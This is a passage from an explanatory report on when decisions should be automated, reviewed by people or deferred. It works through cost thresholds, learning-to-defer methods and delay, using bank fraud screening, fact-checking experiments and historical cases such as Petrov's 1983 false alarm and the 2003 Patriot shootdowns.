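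Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. For one common abnormality, even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, the best arrangement involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

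Radiologists might do better with AI than they did in this experiment. The AI was an academic model from 2019. The radiologists saw 50 examples of its output before they started, and longer training might have reduced their errors. About 48% of them improved with the AI. The experiment also tested only a single probability for a single finding, and an AI that drafts a report or answers questions might affect its users differently.

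### Overlap and double counting

The harm from double counting depends on **information overlap**, the share of the model's information that the reviewer already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no overlap. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, using entirely different evidence. If one flags a patient and the other's result is not yet known, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83%.

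Suppose the doctor and the AI both react to the same mark on the same scan, so that whenever one flags a patient, the other does too. The second flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation will put the chance at 83%.

Amin and colleagues express the effect of showing someone an AI's output as a difference:

change in performance = value of the AI's added information − penalty for misusing it

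The value of the information an AI adds is how much the person's expected loss would fall if they used the AI's output perfectly. The penalty is how much they lose by using it imperfectly. A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily add more information, because it may have improved only on things the person already knew.

To see how overlap affects the balance, Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates a quantity and treats the AI's information as independent of their own. Write *τ*₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ*ₕ for the precision of the person's information and *τ*ₐ for that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. Let *λ* be the overlap. The expected squared errors are:

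- person alone: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ)
- AI alone: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₐ)
- person with AI: 1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ

The first term for the person with AI is the error they would make if the two sources were independent. The second is the error added by overlap between the sources.

When *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ are both 1, the person alone has an error of 0.5. If the overlap is 60%, a weak AI with a precision of 0.2 adds information that would lower the error by 0.0085, but misusing it raises the error by 0.0126, so the person ends up with an error of 0.504. With the same overlap, an AI as well informed as the person, with a precision of 1, adds information that would lower the error by 0.056, and misusing it raises the error by 0.022. The resulting error of 0.467 is lower than either could achieve alone. Researchers call this synergy, whereas augmentation only requires the pair to do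 better than the person alone.

With the same settings, the best arrangement changes with overlap and with the AI's precision as follows.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (low) | never | AI precision below 1.7 | above 1.7 |
| 60% (middling) | AI precision below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 90% (high) | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

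When overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI does harm but a stronger one helps. When overlap is high (above 75% in this example), the person and the AI should work separately, and whichever is better informed should decide.

In every row, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person using it, but only because the person in the model never learns to allow for the overlap. A person who did would always be at least as accurate as the AI. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays fairly constant as an AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources. A new sensor, or a change in what the staff look at, would change the overlap.

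The model is theoretical, and its thresholds are not ready for use in a hospital or a bank. Few organisations could measure their overlap, and the radiologists double counted the AI, as the person in the model does, but also gave it too little weight. The model does suggest that developers could train an AI to predict what people miss, and that organisations could choose reviewers who have different sources from the AI, instead of people who would review the same information again.

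### A test for private information

Comparing a reviewer's accuracy with a model's doesn't show whether the reviewer knows anything the model doesn't. A person can have valuable information and still be less accurate than a model because they use it inconsistently. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test for this extra information separately from accuracy. The test needs only past cases and takes a few steps to run.

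1. Collect cases that include the model's inputs, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome. It is best if the reviewer decided without seeing the model's output, since someone who copies the model will show no sign of knowing more.
2. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. Count the reviewer's errors in the paired cases.
4. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the reviewer's two decisions. Then count the errors again.
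5. Repeat the fourth step 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions have as few errors as the real decisions, the reviewer probably has private information.

A reviewer who knows only the recorded inputs can't tell apart two cases in which those inputs are identical. Any difference in how the reviewer decides them is due to chance, so swapping the two decisions is as likely to help as to hurt.

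Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who had come to an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% needed it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would have caught 98% of those who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

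The test showed that the doctors did add something, although a hospital might have concluded otherwise from those figures. Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the two decisions made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, a swap would have added errors, and in two it would have removed them. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance, so the doctors knew something about those patients that no model could have learned from the nine facts.

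The example also shows that 100 pairs can be too few for this test. Only six swaps made a difference, five for the worse and one for the better, so the result could have been due to chance. When a model has hundreds of inputs, few cases will match on all of them, so the analyst can match cases on the model's score instead. This tests whether the reviewer adds anything to that particular model. Another option is to build two models, one with the reviewer's opinion as an input and one without, and compare them on held-out cases.

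The test can be misleading if the decision affects the outcomes. A bank doesn't usually find out whether a blocked payment was honest, and a patient may stay well because a doctor admitted them. This was less of a problem in the emergency data than in most datasets, because a different specialist decided on treatment after admission and the hospitals could see which discharged patients came back. A bank could get a fairer comparison by releasing a small random sample of low-value payments that its clerks would have blocked.

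### When private information changes the decision

A reviewer can pass this test and still not help with the decision at hand. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what the person knows. That value is zero if nothing the person might say would change the choice.

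Suppose a fraud model gives a $300 payment a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and turning away an honest customer costs the bank $50. Without more information, the bank should block the payment, at an average cost of $25. A clerk can phone the customer to find out whether they are travelling, and the answer is equally likely to change the chance of fraud to 10% or 90%. The bank should then approve the payment in the 10% case, at an average cost of $30, and block it in the 90% case, at an average cost of $5. The call lowers the overall average cost from $25 to $17.50, so the clerk's information is worth $7.50 before subtracting the cost of the call.

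If turning away an honest customer costs only $20, the bank should block the payment even when the chance of fraud is 10%. The clerk learns just as much from the call, but the call is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect in X-ray readings by five radiologists, which contained information that an AI lacked. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, the readers' input tended to be most useful in the cases where it added the most information. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, a reader's opinion would almost never have changed the best decision. Even in the tenth of cases where a reader disagreed most strongly with the AI, it would have done so in fewer than 3%. Sending those cases to a reviewer would have wasted nearly all of the reviewer's time.

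Once an organisation knows that its reviewers have useful private information, it should ask them what that information is. The emergency doctors could find out whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are left out of the risk score. If that accounts for much of their advantage, the hospital can add blood thinners to the model and have a nurse record their use for every patient. The hospital might then no longer need a person to make the decision, though it would still need someone to ask about blood thinners.

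## Calculating which cases to automate and which to review

An organisation can calculate which cases to automate if it knows how often its model and its reviewers are wrong, and what each kind of error costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. The organisation can treat sending a case to a reviewer as another option with its own expected cost.

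### The threshold without a reviewer

Suppose a British bank screens transfers for fraud. Blocking a genuine transfer costs it £20 in phone calls and lost goodwill. Releasing a fraudulent one costs £980, because the bank has to refund the customer. If *p* is the probability of fraud, releasing the transfer costs 980*p* on average and blocking it costs 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = 20/(20 + 980) = 2%

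so a bank with no reviewers should block every transfer with a score above 2%. At a score of 3% it should block even though 97% of such transfers are genuine.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, which is 49 to 1 here. A bank that can't put a price on lost goodwill may still be able to say how many wrongly blocked customers are as bad as one refunded fraud. The formula can also be used to find the ratio implied by an existing threshold. A bank that blocks only above a 50% probability of fraud is treating the two errors as equally bad, which its managers may not have intended.

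### The option to abstain

Chow's rule adds a third option, which is to give no answer and take a fixed penalty. The rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form, in which a model should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for abstaining.

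When there are two possible answers and both errors are equally bad, the model should abstain within a band of probabilities. If the penalty for abstaining is a fraction *c* of the penalty for an error, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) puts the band between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the model abstains when its probability for one of the answers is between 20% and 80%. If *c* is more than 0.5, it should never abstain, because guessing at random has a lower expected penalty.

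This band is centred on 50%, which is consistent with the rule of thumb that a person should review the most uncertain cases. But the bank's errors are not equally bad, which moves the band. If a review costs £5 and the reviewer is always right, the bank should release a transfer when 980*p* is less than £5, so when *p* is below 0.51%. It should block a transfer when 20(1 − *p*) is less than £5, so when *p* is above 75%. It should send everything in between to the reviewer.

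### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the bank's reviewer misses 10% of frauds and blocks 5% of genuine transfers. The expected cost of a review is then the £5 fee plus the cost of both kinds of error:

5 + 0.10 × 980*p* + 0.05 × 20(1 − *p*) = 6 + 97*p*

| Probability of fraud | Release | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.98 | £19.98 | £6.10 | release |
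| 1% | £9.80 | £19.80 | £6.97 | review |
| 3% | £29.40 | £19.40 | £8.91 | review |
| 8% | £78.40 | £18.40 | £13.76 | review |
| 50% | £490.00 | £10.00 | £54.50 | block |

Reviewing costs less than releasing above 0.68% and less than blocking below 12%, so the bank should release transfers below 0.68%, review those from 0.68% to 12% (the review band), and block the rest. Accounting for the reviewer's mistakes hardly changes the band's lower limit, but it reduces the upper limit from 75% to 12%.

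The upper limit falls so far because a reviewer's approval is weak evidence when fraud is likely. The reviewer clears 95% of genuine transfers and 10% of frauds, so among transfers with a score of 50%, about 9.5% of those they clear are fraudulent. This is well above the 2% threshold, so the bank should block every transfer with this score, whatever the reviewer decides. The same is true of any score above about 16%. Between 12% and 16%, the reviewer's opinion can improve the decision, but by less than the £5 it costs.

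This bank should therefore block a transfer with a 50% score without sending it to the reviewer or a more careful model. The reviewer is most useful near 2%, where the model's score implies that the transfer is almost certainly genuine but the expected costs of releasing and blocking it are equal. Review is useful when the best action is uncertain, and that uncertainty can be greatest when there is little doubt about the facts.

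If the reviewer misses half of all frauds, a review costs 6 + 489*p* and the band shrinks to between 1.2% and 2.8%. For other figures, write *M* for the cost of a miss, *F* for the cost of a false alarm, *r* for the cost of a review, *m* for the share of frauds that the reviewer misses and *f* for the share of genuine transfers that they block. The limits are:

- lower limit: (*r* + *fF*)/((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*)
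- upper limit: ((1 − *f*)*F* − *r*)/((1 − *f*)*F* + *mM*)

If the lower limit is above the upper one, there is no band and the bank should not use a reviewer. The bank can easily check this at the 2% threshold, where releasing and blocking both cost £19.60. A review there saves at most £19.60 × (1 − *m* − *f*) before the fee. For the first reviewer this is £16.66, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

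### What the calculation assumes

Errors in the model's scores make the limits less reliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. The bank's lower limit is hard to check because it lies at a very small probability. An analyst would need about 6,500 past transfers with scores near 0.68% to measure their fraud rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If the bank has too few, it can try many pairs of limits on held-out transfers and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. This requires knowing, or estimating, what the reviewer would have decided in each case.

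Every transfer in the example also has the same costs. If only £98 is at stake, the same reviewer should see transfers with scores between 6.7% and 49%. A bank should therefore calculate a separate band for each transfer, based on its amount.

The assumption that reviewers' error rates do not vary with *p* is harder to defend. Frauds with low scores may be the well-disguised ones, which reviewers miss too. Reviewers may also become less careful when they see a low score. The remedy is to measure reviewers' errors separately at different scores and compare the resulting curve with the cost of automation.

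### An experiment with fact-checkers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured such a curve and then tested the division of cases it implied. Ordinary people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers converted its raw scores into calibrated probabilities.

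In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability that a statement was true and could search the web before giving their own. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy improved their chance of winning another $20.

The resulting curve, which Agarwal and colleagues call *V*(*x*), gives the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of *x*. An AI acting alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so the best arrangement is to automate the statements for which this probability exceeds *V*(*x*).

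People and the AI had almost the same overall accuracy, 73.5% and 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability was 100% than when it was 50%, but they still overruled the AI often enough to lose accuracy.

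The curve therefore supports automating decisions on statements outside the range 0.33 to 0.69 and sending the rest to people. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried several arrangements, with eight statements under each.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide every statement, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement, with AI advice | 72.3% |
| AI decides every statement | 73.3% |
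| Selective automation, people without AI advice | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, people with AI advice | 74.9% |

Selective automation, which automates some cases and sends the rest to a reviewer, beat both full automation and giving people advice on every case. Once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, giving people advice on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A small gain is to be expected, because the AI could add little on those statements. When people had no advice, the limits were slightly different, at 0.39 and 0.68.

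A statistical formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time. Dividing the statements achieved nearly all of that gain without requiring anyone to combine two opinions about the same statement.

People did worse than the AI on statements it was confident about mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. The radiologists in the earlier experiment were not overconfident in their own readings.

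The range from 0.33 to 0.69 would be too wide for an organisation that pays its fact-checkers. It is calculated as if the two kinds of error were equally bad and people's time were free. With advice, selective automation took about 20 seconds of human work per statement, averaged over all statements including the automated ones. That is about 33 minutes for every 100 statements, and it produced 1.6 more correct answers than the AI gave alone, or one extra correct answer for about every 21 minutes of work. That may be acceptable for a newspaper checking a serious accusation, but it would be a lot of time for a website sorting millions of posts.

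The experiment also tested whether people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was mostly true, and the predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the results for all the arrangements. The largest gap was for people without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. For the bank, this would mean that a reviewer's error rate across all transfers understates their error rate on transfers inside the review band.

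The mix of cases can also change how people decide. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the AI automatically accepts statements that are more than 58% likely to be true and people judge the rest without advice. People's predicted accuracy is 61.2% if they judge these statements exactly as they did when they saw all of them, and 65.3% if they adjust to the lower share of true statements. Nobody tested this policy, but the difference between the predictions shows why a bank should measure its reviewers' errors again once they see only the transfers inside the band.

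### The same division with a better model

As models improve, fewer cases fall in the uncertain range. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation on 5,000 statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. They kept the curve *V*(*x*) from the first stage and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with the new model's, without running new experiments with people.

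| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Estimated gain over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

The gain fell faster than the number of statements sent to people. For every 100 statements people judged, the arrangement would gain about five correct answers with GPT-4o and three with Sol. Most of the statements Sol left to people were near the edges of the range, where a person has only a small advantage. If people saw Sol's advice on every statement and made the final decision, estimated accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than with Sol alone.

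These estimates assume that people would respond to a 50% from Sol as they did to a 50% from GPT-4o. This could overstate how well people would do. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they could find information it had missed. If a model still gives a statement 50% after searching the web, a person using the same search engine may also be unsure about it. The estimated gain for GPT-4o was also higher than the 1.6 points measured in the experiment.

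Sol's own accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, they found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The result applies to amateurs checking facts that are mostly on the web. A bank clerk with private information might keep a much larger share of the work.

### Learning a deferral rule from past cases

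A review band uses only the model's score, so two transfers with the same score go to the same place even if only one is the kind the reviewer handles well. Learning to defer is a family of methods that use past cases to work out which cases to defer, meaning pass from the model to a reviewer.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea as a correction to methods that looked only at the model's uncertainty. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on uncertainty would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide. If the doctor's errors are concentrated in one group of patients, deferring less often for that group can also make the system fairer.

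Training therefore has to minimise the errors of the whole system. For each past case, let *s* be 1 if the rule defers and 0 if the model decides. The quantity to minimise is the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × reviewer's loss

Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same for every case. In the simplest version of the method, Madras and colleagues find a review band from data by taking an existing model and searching for the two score limits that minimize this sum. A more flexible version lets the decision to defer depend on everything in the record.

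Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "fraud" and "genuine":

1. Collect past cases with the recorded inputs, the true outcome and the expert's decision.
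2. For every case, adjust the model to give the true outcome a higher score.
3. If the expert was right, also adjust it to give "defer" a higher score.
4. On a new case, choose whichever of the three answers has the highest score.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores settle at values that make this choice correct. Each outcome's score becomes its probability divided by 1 + *e*, where *e* is the probability that the expert is right, and the score for "defer" becomes *e*/(1 + *e*). If a transfer has a 70% chance of being genuine and the expert has an 85% chance of judging it correctly, the scores are 0.38 for "genuine", 0.16 for "fraud" and 0.46 for "defer", so the transfer goes to the expert. The bank would also need to include a charge for each deferral and different costs for different errors, which the method allows.

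Training the two parts together helps most when the model is simple or the data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with an expert who is always right about the larger one. A simple model that has to fit both groups may fit neither, but if it can leave the larger group to the expert, it can fit the smaller one well. But such a model may perform poorly on the cases it leaves to the expert, so the organisation can't fall back on it when the expert is away.

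Sometimes the person decides which tasks to hand over to the model. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this reverse arrangement and gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. If its users always book their own business trips, its designer should train it to do well on personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business trips. The model that is most accurate overall can therefore produce worse results than another model when people choose which tasks to give it.

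All of these methods need records of what people decided. Collecting them can be expensive for a rule that chooses between several reviewers, because standard training requires every reviewer to judge every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) developed a method that queries at most one reviewer about each training case and concentrates on cases where the candidate rules still disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

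A band is probably a good starting point for a bank with one team of reviewers and a few thousand past reviews. A manager can check and change the band's two numbers, and the bank can add separate bands for types of transfer on which its reviewers are unusually good or bad. A learned rule becomes more useful when there are many such types and enough reviewed cases of each.

### When there are too few reviewers

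The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer is always available for £5. Suppose that on one day the bank has 3,000 transfers with a score of 1%, 1,500 with a score of 3% and 400 with a score of 8%. All 4,900 belong in the review band, but the staff can review only 1,900.

The bank should rank transfers by how much a review saves compared with the next cheapest action. The table of costs gives a saving of £10.49 at a score of 3%, £4.64 at 8% and £2.83 at 1%. Staff should review the 3% and 8% transfers, and the bank should release the others unchecked. Ranking transfers by how close their scores are to 50% would send the wrong ones to review first, because at a score of 50% a review costs £44.50 more than blocking.

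Raising the price of a review in the formula has the same effect as ranking. At £8 instead of £5, the band narrows to between 1.0% and 9.4%, and the 1% transfers drop out. The extra £3 represents the value of the other work the reviewer could be doing.

That value changes during the day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for experts. The system should defer an answer only if

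probability of an error × cost of an error > cost of the review + cost of lengthening the queue

The last term includes both the wait for this case and the effect on later ones. Each extra case in the queue makes the next deferral more expensive, so deferral is worthwhile only where the model is less reliable. At the bank, a backlog that raised the effective cost of a review to £12 would narrow the band to between 1.5% and 6%. The band could return to its full width on a quiet morning.

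Saketos and colleagues also account for missing and delayed feedback, since a model's answer is checked only if an expert reviews it, and only after it has waited in the queue. If a few early reviews happen to make the model look more accurate than it is, the system may stop sending that kind of answer to experts, which would end the reviews that could correct the estimate. Their method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each level of confidence and relaxes it as reviews come in, which sends more cases to the experts at first.

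The method assumes that the experts are always right, so it is unsuitable for the bank without a correction. Assuming a perfect reviewer would extend the bank's review band up to 75%, and most reviews in the upper part of that band would cost more than they saved. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns during operation which person or model is good at which kind of case, while keeping each one's workload within a long-run limit. Most earlier methods that accounted for workload learned their rules from past data and then kept them fixed.

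### When reviewers' skill changes

A reviewer's error rates can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the women without cancer in the early morning and 71.7% by late morning.

If the share of genuine transfers that the bank's reviewer blocks rose by a similar amount, from 5% to 16%, the band would narrow only a little, to between 0.9% and 10.3%. It would narrow more if the reviewer missed 30% of frauds in the afternoon instead of 10%, with the upper limit falling from 12% to 4.5%. The bank could use a narrower band in the afternoon, or give reviewers shorter shifts if that keeps their error rates down.

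*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the deferral rule automatically. It predicts a reviewer's accuracy from the number of cases they have already handled that session. Accuracy rises while the reviewer warms up and then declines. Because each deferral tires the reviewer a little, the rule has to account for the chance that a harder case will come later. It also keeps the total number of deferrals between a lower and an upper limit.

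Mou and colleagues assume no particular pattern of fatigue. Their rule depends on whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, so it can adjust to a recovery after lunch as well as a decline before it. This requires prompt feedback. A bank that learns about a missed fraud three weeks later can't use that to judge how tired the reviewer is today, so it would have to insert test cases with known answers.

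Both methods beat rules that assumed constant skill, but both were tested on simulated reviewers. Zhang and colleagues drew their fatigue curves from psychological research, and Mou and colleagues based some of theirs on real people labelling images. Fatigue also does not always appear, as the fact-checkers became faster over 30 or 40 statements without losing accuracy. An organisation should compare its own reviewers' error rates early and late in a shift before adopting a rule that allows for fatigue.

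## Weighing the gain from acting quickly

So far, we have assumed that a review costs the bank £5 however long it takes. But a customer whose transfer waits for a reviewer may miss a deadline, or give up and move to another bank. These effects of delay can change whether the bank should automate the decision, even if the data are as uncertain as before.

### How delay narrows the review band

If each review also costs £8 in delay, its expected cost rises from 6 + 97*p* to 14 + 97*p* pounds, and the review band shrinks from 0.68–12% to 1.6–5.1%. The bank should now release a transfer that scores 1% and block one that scores 8%, although it would have reviewed both before.

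A review saves the most at a score of 2%, where it is worth £16.66 before the £5 fee. If the delay costs more than the remaining £11.66, no transfer is worth reviewing and full automation is cheapest. At £2 an hour, the delay reaches that limit in just under six hours. If a reviewer clears one transfer every 15 minutes, a transfer that arrives with 23 already waiting will exceed it.

Some delays do no harm until a deadline passes. If a review arrives too late, the default outcome stands and the bank still pays the £5. Even at a score of 2%, ordering a review makes sense only if at least 30% of reviews arrive in time. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026), which tested AI models for controlling a mobile phone network, found that a rule with no penalty for missed deadlines passed some decisions to a slower model whose answers came too late to use.

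### Fast models that call on slower ones

The slower judge can be another model instead of a person. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to copy a scripted player of the video game Doom. The model typically decides in about two milliseconds. In a test on 30,385 recorded situations, it chose the script's action 96.1% of the time. They calculated that if it acted alone only when it was at least 90% confident, it would handle 90.8% of the situations and choose the script's action in 98.4% of those. The 9.2% passed to a slower judge would include more than 60% of its disagreements with the script.

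This test included no slower judge, and the game was not running. In live play, the small model matched the script on only 88.8% of the decisions it made while it had ammunition, probably because its own mistakes led to situations that the script never produced.

In *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), which used recorded situations, passing a fast model's least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model raised accuracy from 56% to 75%. Passing on a random 30% would have raised it to about 60%. Two other fast models were slightly more accurate on their own, but their confidence did not predict their errors well, and choosing which decisions to pass on by confidence was no better than choosing at random.

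The benefit was much less clear when the game kept running. In most versions of the setup, the slower model's plans were based on information that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old when they took effect. The player never reached the exit, and covered as much of the map with a fixed instruction to explore as with the slower model's plans. The player died less often with the slower model, but this could be chance because there were only three games per version.

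When a deadline is strict, a more accurate inspector may be no help if its decisions arrive late. Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a gate 400 milliseconds after passing a camera, and goes through unless a decision to stop it has arrived. An added delay of up to 380 milliseconds did not affect a perfect inspector's results. At 400 milliseconds, every decision was late, and the perfect inspector did no better than the small model. Making the belt wait for each decision kept errors down but reduced output. With a delay of 600 milliseconds, the small model's line handled about 60 parts a minute, compared with 250 on a belt that didn't wait.

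Acting faster can also reduce accuracy too much to be worthwhile. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) scores language models by how long the right decision is in force while new text keeps arriving. Switching off step-by-step reasoning made one model, Terra, 0.77 seconds faster, and its score rose to 55.5%. Another model, Luna, became 1.13 seconds faster but lost 46 points of accuracy, and its score fell to 30.9%.

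### What waiting is worth

Waiting is valuable if useful information will arrive in the meantime. Suppose the bank has 1,000 transfers with a score of 10%, so about 100 are fraudulent. Its cheapest immediate option is to review them, at an expected cost of £15.70 each. Suppose also that within a day other victims will report the accounts receiving 90 of the 100 fraudulent transfers, and that nobody will report an honest account. If the bank waits, it can block those 90 and release the other 910 without a review. The ten remaining frauds will then cost it £9,800, or £9.80 for each of the 1,000 transfers. Waiting is therefore better than an immediate review if a day's delay costs less than £5.90 per transfer.

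Waiting is worth more when an error can't be undone. The bank can hold a transfer and release it tomorrow, but once it sends the money, it may never get it back. Two military false alarms show how much can depend on waiting.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five nuclear missiles on their way from the United States. Such missiles take about half an hour to arrive, so the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the alarm. He decided it was false, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts.

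The satellite data could show flashes of light but not what caused them. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would be likely to begin, and the system did not use that knowledge. Dismissing a real attack would have left Soviet leaders with less warning time, whereas confirming a false one might have led them to start a nuclear war. According to the article, we should not draw a general rule from this case, because nobody hears about the occasions when such systems correctly raise no alarm. It is also possible that another officer would have reported an attack.

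Early on 23 March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait faced a similar decision and fired, shooting down a British Tornado and killing both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

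The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had delayed firing. But the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

The crew also had little reason to expect a hostile aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. Coalition forces flew more than 41,000 sorties in the war, so a system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat would have produced about four false targets. A Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft that April, killing its American pilot. But Patriots also destroyed eight Iraqi missiles, and possibly a ninth, according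 to MIT Technology Review.

SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel concluded the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. But the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say, so a larger role would have helped only if they also had more information, or training that encouraged them to use the whole minute.

### Speed and uncertainty together

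Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, recommends leaving people out of quick, standardised and frequent decisions in which errors do little harm. Ivanov argues that people should take part when a decision is complex, its outcome is highly uncertain and it raises significant ethical issues. This advice does not settle what to do when a decision is both urgent and uncertain. The table separates urgency from uncertainty.

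| | Small gain from speed | Large gain from speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low uncertainty** | Amazon's orders for goods that sell steadily: automate if this saves work | A combat aircraft about to hit the ground: automate |
| **High uncertainty** | Robodebt's claims about past years: wait and ask for payslips | An earthquake warning: prepare the response in advance |

Amazon's purchasing system works in weekly cycles, according to *Uncertainty, Data Quality, and Decision Thresholds*. A buyer could spend an hour checking an order for a steady seller without losing much, so whether to automate such orders depends mainly on the cost of labour. A computer can compare an aircraft's position with a map of the ground, but the pilot may have only seconds to react. Robodebt's supposed debts were often years old, so the government would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for payslips.

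Earthquake warnings are urgent and uncertain. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage. Sensors near the source can detect the fast waves and send a warning that arrives before the slow ones, but nobody has time to study the readings first. On 11 March 2011, Japan's weather agency warned the public 8.6 seconds after its sensors first detected the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake. People throughout the Tohoku region had at least 15 seconds of warning before strong shaking began. Railway sensors also triggered the brakes on the region's bullet trains, and none of the trains carrying passengers derailed.

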